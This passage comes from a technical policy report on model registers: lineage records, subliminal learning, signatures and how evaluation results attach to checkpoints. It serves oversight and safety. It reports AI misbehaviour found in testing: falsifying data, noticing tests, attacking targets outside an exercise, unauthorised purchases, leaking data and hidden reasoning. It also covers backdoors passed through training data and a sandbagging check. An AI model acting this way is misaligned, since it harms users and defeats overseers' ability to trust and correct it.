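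The developer first has to decide whether a system poses a higher risk than anything it has released. The system could be riskier because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a new way that makes unwanted goals harder to rule out. A model that reasons in strings of numbers instead of human language would be an example of the last. If none of these applies, the developer has nothing to report beyond any basic legal requirement.

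If the system is in scope, the developer checks whether its previous safety case still holds. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The developer has to consider whether a model or a malicious employee would have the means, motive or opportunity to cause harm. If any of the three has increased since the last report, or a serious and unforeseen incident has occurred, the developer updates the safety case within 14 days. The update is comprehensive if the old argument has largely failed and targeted if only part of it has. If there was no safety case, the developer writes one.

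Finally, if three months have passed since the previous report, the developer sends another, which may be much the same.

If the company has released one of the two release candidates in the example family, and the other is very similar, five of the nine versions would be in scope. The base model and the three helpful-only models have fewer safeguards than the public product, and the long-running agent is more capable. The distilled models would be out of scope because they are weaker and have the same safeguards.

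Delaney and colleagues allow a developer to report only on the riskiest of several similar models, but they want separate safety arguments for the danger that a model will act against its developer and the danger that a malicious employee will misuse it. The agent is probably the greatest concern for the first danger, while a helpful-only model is more useful to a malicious employee. The company would therefore probably report on two of the five, the agent and the most capable helpful-only model, and explain why the arguments cover the other three.

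This advice works less well for a register than for reports, because the comparison is always with the company's public models. When the company releases a stronger model, an internal model can fall out of scope even though nobody has changed it, made it harder to steal or reassessed it, so the register should keep its entry.

### Small changes that add up

The most serious problem with any rule based on significant changes is that an internal model may never change significantly on any particular day. Kwon and Casper argue that companies have good reasons to keep a public model stable, since customers build products on it, but few such reasons to keep an internal model stable. Over time, staff can fine-tune an internal model on company data, connect it to other systems and give it new permissions. They can also split one assessed model into several variants that develop separately. A model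 may go from experiment to everyday tool with no clear point of deployment.

Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts daily throughout February. By March its abilities may be quite different, but if the company judged each adjustment immaterial, it would have had no duty to disclose anything in between. Kwon and Casper see the same gap in the EU's code and the laws in California and New York, because they all leave the company to decide what is material.

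Delaney and colleagues recognise the problem, and their quarterly report is meant to protect against it. However, a team that updates a model every working day would produce more than 60 versions between reports. The 14-day update might come sooner, but only if somebody noticed that the earlier safety case no longer held.

The argument is weaker against the minimal records. Even if development feels continuous to the people doing it, new weights have to be saved as files to survive a restart, and software can record each file as easily on the sixtieth day as on the first. For full entries, though, Kwon and Casper show that people cannot safely decide by looking at one change at a time.

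A better method is to compare each version with the last one that had a full assessment. Suppose a model needs a new full entry when its score on a hacking test rises by more than five points, and a team makes ten updates that each add two points. If evaluators compare each version with the one before, no update requires a new entry, although the final model scores 20 points more than the original. If they compare it with the last fully assessed version, the third update exceeds the limit with a rise of six points, and the team writes a new entry. That version becomes the new point of comparison, so the sixth and ninth updates also require new entries.

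Testing every update would be expensive, so the developer would also need simpler signals for when to test. It could require a new assessment after a fixed number of weeks, after a certain amount of training compute, or whenever somebody removed a safeguard or gave the model access to a sensitive system. According to Kwon and Casper, mechanical limits such as compute are easy to check but may not track risk closely. Triggers based on what a system does track it better, but outsiders have to rely on the company's own account of that behavior. This is less of a problem inside the company, because the people who run the register can check the permissions and training records themselves.

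The total also has to follow the model across teams. SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold would not have worked this way. According to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a person would have had obligations for fine-tuning an existing model only after personally spending $10 million. Two companies that each spent $6 million on the same model, one after the other, would both have stayed under the limit. That may be fair to the second company, which cannot always know what the first one did. But teams in the same company can share that information, so if one team passes a model to another after two small updates, the second team should add its changes to the first team's total.

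If five teams start from the same assessed checkpoint, each team's variant accumulates its own changes relative to that checkpoint. A new assessment of one variant should reset the count of changes only for that variant and its descendants. Otherwise, a reassuring result for one variant could be applied to the other four, even though they had been changing in different ways for months.

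## Recording what each model was made from

A developer can add up the changes made to a model as it passes between teams only if the register shows which model each team started from. This information is part of the model's lineage. Software can record lineage with little effort during training, but a developer that doesn't do this often can't recover the lineage afterwards.

### How software captures lineage

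Suppose a team takes a chat model from the example family and trains it further by reinforcement learning. The training software should write a run record before training begins, because a run that crashes after three days can still leave usable checkpoints behind. The record contains an identifier for the run, the version of the code, the settings, the hash of the starting checkpoint, the versions of the datasets and training tasks, and a list of any other models involved, such as one that scores the attempts.

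Each time the job saves a checkpoint, the software computes a hash that identifies it. A frontier model is too large for one machine, so many machines each write a piece of the checkpoint. The software hashes every piece, lists the pieces with their hashes, and hashes the list to produce the hash for the whole checkpoint.

The checkpoint's record then points to the run record, which points to the parent checkpoint. Pointing from child to parent is convenient because the parent already exists, and nobody has to edit its record when a team builds on it. The register can still list a parent's children by searching for every record that points to it.

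Later stages add more links. A checkpoint saved during training usually includes extra numbers needed to resume the run. Engineers remove these and change the file format before deploying the model. The weights stay the same but the hash changes, so without a link the register would list the two files as unrelated models. Quantised copies also need a link to the original, and a merged model needs one to each of its parents.

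A developer can also make old records hard to alter by putting a hash of the parent's record into the child's, so that any later change to the parent's record would break the match. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies and found several designs of this kind. One combined the hashes of datasets, code, settings and weights into a single hash and stored it on a blockchain. Another kept model ancestry in a ledger that allowed additions but no deletions. Many of the 44 studies proposed designs or prototypes, but few tested them in long-term use. Inside one company, a ledger controlled by a team that doesn't train models would probably give most of the benefit without a blockchain.

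### Two queries on the example family

Lineage forms a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. In this drawing of part of the example family, each arrow runs from a parent to a child. A dashed arrow means the child started from the parent's weights, and a dotted arrow means the parent produced training data for the child.

```
base model --+--> helpful-only model
             |
             +--> chat model --+--> run 12 --+--> candidate A --> 4-bit copy
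                               |             |
                               |             +..> distilled model
                               |             |
                               |             +--> long-running agent
                               |                          :
                               |                          v
                               +--> run 15 --------> candidate B
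```

Runs 12 and 15 are reinforcement learning runs that started from the chat model. Three teams built on the last checkpoint of run 12. One trained it into release candidate A, another trained it into the long-running agent, and the third distilled it into a smaller model. Candidate B started from run 15, but its team also trained it on transcripts of the agent's work.

If the developer discovers a fault in run 12's scoring, it can find every model the fault could have affected by following the arrows from run 12. These lead to candidate A, the distilled model and the agent. The arrows from those three lead to the 4-bit copy and candidate B. No arrows lead further, so the search ends there.

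If the fault was there from the start, 211 files could be affected. Run 12 and the runs that produced candidate A, the agent and candidate B left 50 files each, the distillation run left 10, and there is one quantised copy. A search along the dashed arrows alone would have found 151 files and missed the distilled model and candidate B, which might be the next public product. The models on the list are not necessarily faulty, but the developer now knows which ones to test.

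The second query runs backwards. Before releasing candidate B, a manager asks what went into it. Run 15 and the agent are one step back, the chat model and run 12 are two steps back, and the base model is three steps back. With only the dashed arrows, the query would have returned run 15, the chat model and the base model, and the manager would not have learned that a faulty run had contributed.

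Datasets can be points in the graph too. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) describes a case where this would have helped. The Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion samples used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Many other image generators derive from Stable Diffusion, and nobody could list them all. A company with good records could produce such a list for its own models with the descendants query, including when a court or agency orders it to delete models derived from certain data.

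### Traits that pass through training data

Experiments on subliminal learning suggest that the dotted arrows are necessary even when staff have read the training data and found nothing wrong with it. In subliminal learning, one model picks up a trait from data that another model produced, even though the data has no visible connection to the trait.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original subliminal learning experiments, by Cloud and colleagues in 2025. They gave a "teacher" model an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes expressed a fondness for cats too, with answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and showed it in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B.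 Schrodi and colleagues later reproduced it in Gemma 3, another small open model.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which capabilities and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off) passed between models in the same way as a harmless preference for cats. It also reports that the teacher and student must share a base model for this to happen. The effect is therefore especially relevant to a developer whose models mostly descend from a few pretraining runs. Much of the transfer depends on the rare points in a text where teachers with different traits would have chosen different next fragments. Hiding those points from the student mostly removed the effect, but a person reading the data would have no reason to notice them.

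A model can also influence another by scoring its attempts in reinforcement learning, without writing any of its training text. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a judge's hidden trait could reach the student through these scores, though not for every pair of traits or every student. The transfer disappeared when the researchers removed only the difference in reward between judges. A third route is the selection of training data, according to work cited in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026).

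There are good reasons not to overstate the danger. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* also cites two studies that found the effect brittle. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only an adapter. If that is right, models whose developers retrain all the weights may be much less exposed. This is hard to check for the GPT results because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service.

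Recording the links is worthwhile even if the effect is rare, because the run record needs only one more line for each model that wrote, selected or scored training data. The graph would also show which of these links deserve most attention. Candidate B and the agent both descend from the chat model, so they meet the shared-base condition. The distilled model does not meet it if it had its own, smaller pretraining run, although it could still pick up run 12's visible habits by ordinary imitation.

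### Anthropic's accidental training on written reasoning

Anthropic's accidental training against chains of thought is a case where data links matter. Developers want to be able to find signs of planned misbehavior in these written reasoning steps. If training rewards or punishes what the model writes there, the model may learn to leave those signs out.

Anthropic found that the technical error that affected Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 had given the code that computes rewards access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. Anthropic thought it plausible that Mythos Preview had become somewhat better at reasoning without writing its thoughts down, or at keeping secrets.

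*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, a critique on the Alignment Forum, describes an earlier, separate error in Opus 4.6 that affected fewer than 0.01% of samples. Those samples were concentrated near the end of training, where they could still have influenced the final model, so a run record that gave only the proportion of affected data would have been misleading. The reasoning of the older Claude Opus 4 had also been exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to avoid this.

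In the discussion of the critique, one commenter doubted that the 8% error had done any harm, since a program that checks whether an office task is finished doesn't use the model's reasoning. Others replied that a reward model, which judges answers instead of running a fixed check, would naturally give a lower score to a stated plan to cheat. Anthropic's account partly supports this reply, because the code that had access to the reasoning included reward models in some cases.

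The error may also reach later models. Early in Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic used transcripts from earlier models, which had themselves learned from transcripts of still earlier ones. This chain goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. The critique warns that future models could partly inherit obscured reasoning if Anthropic trains them on the affected models' transcripts. A register that recorded only which weights each model started from would miss this chain. Anthropic also selected some of Mythos Preview's training examples with filters that could see the reasoning, so those filters belong in its lineage too.

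Policy statements are a poor substitute for run records here. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to Claude Opus 4.5's system card saying it had continued to refrain from training on the model's reasoning. Nothing suggests that this was untrue of Opus 4.5. But the later error went unnoticed through the training of at least two models, so the company can be sure about a particular run only by checking which reward code the run used and what data that code could access.

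Lineage records would not have detected the error. The critique suggests that someone could have inspected 100 random inputs to the reward code. Because the error affected 8% of inputs, the chance that all 100 would look normal is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The earlier error affected under 0.01%, so the same inspection would have missed it at least 99% of the time. A developer may discover an error that rare only months later, and will then need to find every model made in the meantime.

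### What MLflow and Weights & Biases record

Developers do not have to build all of this themselves, because widely used programs such as MLflow and Weights & Biases already track machine-learning experiments. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, such programs collect a run's results along with its settings, dataset references, and details of the machines it ran on. MLflow also has a model registry, in which each model has a name and numbered versions, and a version can link to the run that produced it. Weights & Biases can draw a lineage graph from the inputs and outputs declared for each run.

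The tracking program records only what a script declares. If a researcher's script loads a checkpoint directly from a folder without declaring it, the graph will show a new model with no parent. The program also won't show that a dataset called "agent_logs_v3" came from the long-running agent unless somebody recorded that when creating the dataset. The company also has to supply labels such as "no refusal training" and limits on permitted use. Tracking software provides a place to record lineage, but the company still has to require its use.

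*Model Lake* (Garouani, Ravat and Valles-Parlangeau, 2025) criticises ordinary registries for storing models without the history of their data. It proposes one system for an organisation's datasets, code and models, in which each new model's record includes the source and version of its data, the settings and the results. It warns that a large store with poor descriptions can become a "model swamp" in which users can't find or understand anything. The proposal is mostly conceptual, but the criticism applies to a developer whose trainers and evaluators keep separate lists.

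### A registry for DeepSeek-V4 post-training

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute in China, describes a more detailed design. The institute's team further trained two DeepSeek-V4 models, the larger with 1.6 trillion weights, on planning problems such as scheduling and resource allocation. The team's registry covers five stages: continued pretraining, fine-tuning on examples, conversion to a standard file format, deployment and evaluation.

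When each stage finishes, the software writes a manifest, a small file with the paths, the main settings and links to earlier stages. One copy stays beside the stage's output and another goes into a central registry, which is a collection of text files rather than a database. If the central copy is unavailable, the record is still in the same folder as the weights. Engineers can put different weights behind the same public-facing name and network address, so the design identifies a model by the manifest in its weights folder rather than by its name.

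The most useful idea is to give each link a confidence level. The highest level means that the later stage read the earlier stage's manifest directly. The next means that one job loaded a checkpoint from the same path where another job had saved one. The team has reserved a third level for links inferred from logs, and the last level is "missing". Staff can register old runs from whatever configuration files survive, and the dashboard shows any gaps. A developer starting a register with years of old checkpoints would have many links at the lower levels, and it would be better to label them that way than to guess.

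The design has weaknesses that would matter more in a larger company. A path match can be wrong if someone replaces the files in a folder between the save and the load. A hash would expose the replacement, but the published design does not mention hashing the weights. The link from an evaluation to a model is also optional. If the person running the test doesn't supply the deployment manifest, the test still runs, but nobody can automatically trace the score to a particular set of weights.

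The links also run only from one stage to the next. The team used models to generate some of its training data, but the design does not describe any link back to those models. A record of the example family would therefore include the dashed arrows but not the dotted ones.

### Why a lost record usually stays lost

A developer that loses the record of how it trained a model can rarely reconstruct that record by training the model again. Programmers can sometimes do this with an ordinary program by rebuilding it from its source code and checking that the result is identical. But rerunning a training job requires its exact settings and data, which the developer has lost, and repeating a frontier pretraining run would be extremely expensive.

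Even with identical settings and unlimited money, the second run would produce different weights. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each addition gives 100.4, which it rounds back to 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. In a large training run, the order depends on which chip finishes first. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that such differences compound over millions of training steps, and that changes in drivers and other supporting software can add further differences.

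They conclude that the original run record is the only authoritative account of how a checkpoint was made. Steps that give the same output every time, such as changing a file's format and many kinds of quantisation, are a partial exception. If the developer finds a 4-bit file with no lineage, engineers can quantise each of the finished models again with the same software and settings and see whether any result has the same hash. A match would show which model the file was made from. For a checkpoint from a reinforcement learning run, engineers could compare its weights with those of possible parents, but a close resemblance would show only that the models were related, not which data or scoring rules the run used.

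### Lineage tracing on Hugging Face

The best recent evidence on how lineage records fail comes from public models. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing them, and 95 software developers who use models from the site. In one place, the paper says that only 27.9% of publishers and 31.4% of users trace lineage beyond a model's immediate parent. In another, it gives the same figures as the shares who have been able to trace the lineage of models they want to reuse.

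| Obstacle to tracing lineage | Publishers | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Information scattered across sites and papers | 54.0% | 42.1% |
| Creators did not document the base model | 40.0% | 45.3% |
| Overlapping adaptations that are hard to separate | 36.0% | 24.2% |
| No clear links from later models to earlier ones | 36.0% | 22.1% |
| No standard format | 34.0% | 27.4% |
| Inconsistent names | 26.0% | 23.2% |

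Respondents who wanted to verify a base model mostly relied on the site's own labels, published papers and the reputation of the organisation behind it. Only 24.0% of publishers and 14.7% of users audited a model manually or inspected its weights. If they found a flaw in a model they had built on, both groups were more likely to test their own models for it than to trace systematically which ones depended on the flawed model. Testing is sensible for a few models but would be slow for 2,125 files, and it may not reveal a subtle problem in a model's reasoning.

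Only about 7% of the publishers and 5% of the users whom Ajibode and colleagues invited took part in the survey, and people who care about documentation may have been more willing to answer. The survey also excluded anyone whose email address was not public.

The Hugging Face percentages can't be used to estimate how often a frontier developer's own records fail. A developer controls the storage and most of the training software, so it can refuse to start a job that has no run record. It can also ask its staff about a model's parent, whereas on Hugging Face the person who made the parent may be a stranger who has stopped replying.

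Some causes of incomplete documentation probably also apply inside companies. Nearly two-thirds of publishers said that time pressure often or always kept them from documenting a model fully, and staff at a company racing to release its next model are unlikely to have more spare time. Only about 13% said the same of competitive concerns, so not needing to keep secrets from colleagues would solve little. Colleagues evidently have trouble finding each other's models too, since one publisher wanted clear naming rules to "stop bugging my coworkers to explain where they stored the latest model weights".

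### AI bills of materials

A standard format would remove one of the obstacles reported in the survey. Software companies already use bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of a program's components. When researchers find a dangerous flaw in a common component, a company can search its lists to see which products contain that component. An AI bill of materials extends these lists to models and datasets.

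The two main formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. SPDX comes from the Linux Foundation, and version 3.0 added a set of fields for AI, known as the AI profile. The fields cover such things as a model's type, its training, its limitations and its safety risk assessment. SPDX stores a link between two items as a statement of its own, for example that a model was trained on a certain dataset or descends from another model. CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP, has a component type for machine-learning models and puts a model's ancestors inside its own record. A shortened CycloneDX record for candidate B might look like this:

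```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.6",
  "components": [{
    "type": "machine-learning-model",
    "name": "candidate-B",
    "version": "checkpoint-50",
    "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9f2c..." }],
    "pedigree": {
      "ancestors": [{
        "type": "machine-learning-model",
        "name": "run-15",
        "version": "checkpoint-50"
      }]
    },
    "modelCard": {
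      "modelParameters": {
        "datasets": [{ "ref": "agent-transcripts-v3" }]
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

The record lists the hash, the parent and a dataset. The dataset would need its own record identifying the long-running agent as the writer of the transcripts. Otherwise, the records would not connect the model to that agent. A developer would probably also need its own labels for less common links, such as the link to a model that only scored attempts during training.

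Ajibode and colleagues report that AI bills of materials are not yet widely adopted and have little tool support. They also cite research that found the bills hard to produce or audit because the necessary data is missing. A frontier developer therefore can't use a bill of materials in place of a register. Software could generate a bill from good lineage records whenever a customer or auditor asked for one, but without those records staff would have to fill it in from memory.

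Government guidance is similar but focuses more on data than on checkpoints. In May 2025, US security agencies including CISA and the NSA published joint advice with Australian, British and New Zealand partners on securing the data used in AI. It recommends tracking where data came from, signing it cryptographically, and recording its history in an append-only ledger. A developer could apply the same advice to checkpoints with few changes.

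### What a signature proves

A signature makes changes to a record or a model detectable. To sign a model, the developer's software hashes every file in the model and signs the list of hashes with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature and then recompute the hashes. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for this in April 2025.

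If the check succeeds, the files are the ones that someone with access to the secret key signed. If an intruder replaced the base model with a sabotaged version, every team at the company that loaded it would see the check fail instead of unknowingly building on it. The developer can sign the lineage record together with the weights so that nobody can later attach a different history to the same file.

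The signature does not prove that the history was accurate when the developer signed it. If a researcher forgot to declare the agent's transcripts, candidate B's incomplete record would still have a valid signature. The signature is also not evidence that the model is safe, since a developer can sign a helpful-only model as easily as a public one. It also stays valid if a thief copies the signed file to another computer.

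Signatures are also only as trustworthy as the systems that make them. In early 2026, attackers compromised the automated build system behind LiteLLM, a widely used program for connecting to AI models, and published a version that stole passwords and keys. Cesarano and Monperrus use the case to show that a compromised build system can attach valid signatures to malicious code. Someone who took over a training cluster could likewise produce a model with a backdoor and records that look correct. An independent party could detect tampering in an ordinary program by rebuilding it and comparing the results, but a second training run would give different weights even if nobody had tampered with the first.

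Cesarano and Monperrus suggest reducing how much people have to take on trust. Independent checkers could repeat the predictable steps, such as preparing data and quantising models, and compare hashes. Only the training itself would then need other evidence. That evidence could come from rerunning the training and checking whether the result falls within the expected range of variation, or from special hardware that produces a verifiable record of the code it ran. Neither method yet works at the scale of a frontier training run.

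## Tying test results, safeguards and permissions to the right checkpoint

A lineage record shows staff which checkpoint they have and what went into it, but information about how it behaves, which protections surround it and who may use it comes from tests and decisions. That information is easy to attach to the wrong model. The manager who asked in May about a test from March had a result, but nobody could say which file it belonged to. Even if the evaluators had known, they could only have described how that file behaved under the test conditions.

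### Why a result belongs to one checkpoint in one setup

Evaluators always test weights as part of a setup that also includes a system prompt, tools, a limit on computing power and perhaps filters. Changing any part of the setup can change the score.

A system prompt can even reverse a comparison between two models. Anthropic measures how often its models acknowledge other points of view when they write about politics. Through the API, which developers use to build on Claude, the models had no added instructions, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged other views 41.4% of the time, compared with 45.7% for the older Sonnet 5. On the claude.ai website, where Anthropic's system prompt asks for even-handedness, Sonnet 5.5 did so 60.2% of the time, compared with 52.9% for Sonnet 5. A record stating only that Sonnet 5.5 had improved on Sonnet 5 would therefore be accurate only for the website.

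Instructions can matter as much in safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in simulated office work, GPT-5.6 Sol did something harmful, such as making an unauthorised purchase or leaking data, 18.8% of the time. The rate fell to 8.0% when OpenAI gave the model a written policy on when to ask for the user's approval. For the newer Astra, the same policy reduced the rate only from 3.4% to 3.0%. The effect of an instruction therefore depends on the model, so evaluators can't measure it once and apply the result to every variant.

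The UK government's AI Security Institute found an even larger effect in simulated hacking exercises. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly.

The setup can also determine which model answers. Claude Fable 5's safeguards send some requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. The fallback rate on the ProgramBench benchmark was 100%. If a tester filed a score affected by fallback under Fable 5's hash, the record would partly or wholly describe Opus 4.8.

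### What to store with each result

Delaney and colleagues want developers to give regulators the prompts, scoring criteria and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps), so that others can repeat a test. A register entry needs the same information and a little more.

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Hash of the weights and of any adapter, plus the hash of any other model that answered |
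| Date | When the test ran |
| Test | Name and version |
| Prompts | System prompt and task instructions, with version numbers |
| Tools | Programs, files and network access available to the model |
| Sampling settings | How much randomness the software allowed in the model's choice of words, and how many attempts it made |
| Compute allowed | Reasoning effort and limits on time or text |
| Safeguards | Filters and monitors switched on during the test |
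| Result | Score, number of tasks, margin of error and treatment of refusals |
| Evaluator | Team or outside organisation, and any limits on its access |

Testing software could fill in most of these fields automatically. Some fields that look like minor technical details can change what a score means.

For example, an attack's reported success rate depends on how many attempts the tester counts. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ᵏ. A tester could honestly report either the 1% chance for one attempt or the roughly 14% chance for 15.

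How refusals are scored matters just as much, because it can move the same set of answers from below a level of concern to above it. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons and set 80% as the level that would cause concern. Astra answered 38 correctly, or 63.33%. When OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct, to avoid underestimating the model, the score rose to 54, or 90.00%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra separately, leaves refused questions out of its scores. Applying that method here would remove 16 questions and give 38 out of 44, or 86.4%, which is also above the level of concern.

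Tests also have versions. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reported that the company had updated its version of VCT, a test of practical virology knowledge. On the old version, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. On the new one, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic did not consider the differences meaningful, which seems reasonable, but someone comparing an old score with a new one could easily draw the wrong conclusion about which model was stronger.

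Developers make mistakes in these records too. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a set of health tests nearly three weeks after publication because it had configured the tests wrongly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 includes a correction saying that the model had no limit on tokens (fragments of text) in one test, although Anthropic had first reported a limit of a million. A register should keep the original record alongside any correction, because somebody may already have approved a use based on the wrong figure.

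The record should also include the evaluator's judgement of the results. Apollo Research tested a near-final version of Astra for three days. In one simulated research task, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because it had little time and the model's reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. If staff copied only the 0.17% into a register, a later reader might trust the result far more than Apollo did.

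### Snapshots and helpful-only models in system cards

Developers already test several checkpoints, which they often call snapshots, before a release. Anthropic evaluates snapshots throughout training, including some that are helpful-only, and bases its final judgement on both the release candidate and the trend leading up to it.

Anthropic's tests of automated influence campaigns show why it needs to test both finished and helpful-only versions of a model. The finished Claude Opus 5 refused to take part, so testing it alone would not have shown whether it could run a campaign. The helpful-only version tried, and Anthropic found it well below the necessary capability. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 later scored in the range that Anthropic associates with the second tier of its scale for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called that result inconclusive because the test appeared too easy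 for current models and used simulated people. Still, the low result for Opus 5 would have been a poor guide to Mythos 5.1.

OpenAI published a comparison of Astra and "a new helpful-only model" on four biology tests. The tests' thresholds are the scores at which OpenAI would start to worry that a model has the most dangerous level of ability.

| Test | Threshold | Astra | Helpful-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
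| Predicting how mutations affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Predicting which coronaviruses enter which cells | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Predicting how a virus of bacteria evolves (lower is better) | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 |
| Picking the protein that binds to a target | 30% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The helpful-only model did slightly better on two tests and slightly worse on one, and neither model came close to a threshold. Differences this small could be due to chance, so they are weak evidence that Astra's refusals hid much ability on these tests, which involve predicting laboratory results rather than answering openly harmful requests. The 16 missing answers in the multiple-choice test suggest that refusals matter much more there.

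OpenAI put the higher of the two mutation test scores in its summary table. That is a cautious choice for a public document, but a register would need to link the score to the model that produced it.

Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 has a similar problem. The introduction to its findings says that all the evaluations in that part of the card used the final snapshot, but a later passage says that several scores came from an earlier helpful-only snapshot because the final model tended to refuse. The difference could matter for a virology task with a threshold of 0.80, because the text doesn't make clear which snapshot earned the reported score of 0.81. Anthropic's decision did not depend on this, as it was already treating the model as dangerous enough to need the corresponding protections. A hash beside each score would identify the snapshot that produced it.

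Mixing snapshots in one sample can also make it unclear which checkpoint a test result describes. Anthropic checked whether Claude Opus 4.6 was deliberately underperforming in dangerous-capability tests by having another model grade 1,000 transcripts. The sample came from two partly trained snapshots, the final model and a helpful-only snapshot, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Pooling them is a sensible way to look for a problem anywhere in the run, but a single rate for the whole sample would not describe any one of the four snapshots. Each transcript should therefore keep the hash of the snapshot that produced it.

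### When a relative can use the same result

Testing every checkpoint in full would be too expensive, so developers sometimes use a test of one model as evidence about another. Delaney and colleagues accept this for costly evaluations that are recent and "remain valid". A register needs a more precise rule for deciding when an evaluation remains valid.

Anthropic usually infers that a weaker model is below a risk threshold because a stronger one is. It concluded that Claude Sonnet 5.5 does not reach its higher risk thresholds because Opus 5.5 does not reach them and is more capable on most tests. The two models are close, at 167.93 and 169.12 on Anthropic's combined index of ability, so the exceptions to "most" matter a lot. Even the much smaller Haiku 5.5 beat Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on one part of a test about RNA sequences. Anthropic investigated and found that Haiku struggled to use its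 predictions to design anything. Inferring from a weaker model to a stronger one can also mislead, since Astra is generally much stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol but scored 0.0% on the protein-binding test, compared with Sol's 7.6%.

The argument does not work for safeguards, because a weaker model can be easier to attack. On a benchmark of hidden malicious instructions, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 7.1% of the time against Haiku 5.5 and 1.0% against Opus 5.5.

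A developer could therefore use different rules for carrying over test results about abilities and safeguards. It could carry over a result about a dangerous ability to another model if the tested model was at least as capable in that field, had at least as many tools and as much compute, and did not score lower because of refusals. The result should also be well clear of the threshold, since a small difference between the models could otherwise change the conclusion. A result about a safeguard should carry over only if nothing since the test could have weakened the safeguard, so almost any further training would rule this out.

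Test results for one version of a model may not apply to another with identical weights if the two use different amounts of computing power. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, as quoted by the website 4o4-ai, the Pro version uses extra computing power in parallel. OpenAI generally relied on its tests of the ordinary version but ran separate ones where the extra compute "could materially impact" the risks or the safeguards needed.

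Staff should carry over a result only once, because small changes between checkpoints add up. Every carried-over result should link to the original test, so that the person approving it has to compare the new checkpoint with the one that evaluators tested.

### When a result expires

If a checkpoint scored 54% on 4 March, that remains true, but the developer's justification for relying on the score in a new decision can expire. Further training does not cause it to expire, because training produces new weights, which have a different hash and start with no test results.

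A result should expire early if someone discovers a fault in the test. In the protein-binding test, the model had to pick from five candidates without knowing how many were correct. OpenAI found that some interim checkpoints had worked out that only one was correct, because a variable name in the test environment included "single_true". OpenAI decided to retire the test, partly because of such limitations. With good test records, its staff could list every checkpoint whose approval had relied on the test.

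Better testing methods can also make a result out of date, even though the stored weights never change. OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on ability, since better prompts, longer runs or fine-tuning might reveal more. A finding that a model can't do something is therefore likely to become outdated sooner than a finding that it can.

An incident can have the same effect. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models would act in unintended harmful ways from very low to low. Incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain of its earlier judgement. A register should let staff mark all the results that an incident calls into question, including results for models that were not involved.

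A fixed expiry date on test results guards against changes that nobody notices. A developer might accept capability test results for six months but safeguard test results for only three, because people keep finding new ways around safeguards. These periods are a matter of judgement, but if they are very short, evaluators will spend their time repeating tests without learning anything new.

### The rule applied to three variants

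Release candidate A's refusal results don't apply to the helpful-only model in the example family, because that model has no refusal training. The developer may be more tempted to do the reverse and treat the helpful-only model's test scores as an upper limit on what candidate A could do. Anthropic did something similar when it gave Mythos 5.1's testers an earlier helpful-only snapshot that it considered representative.

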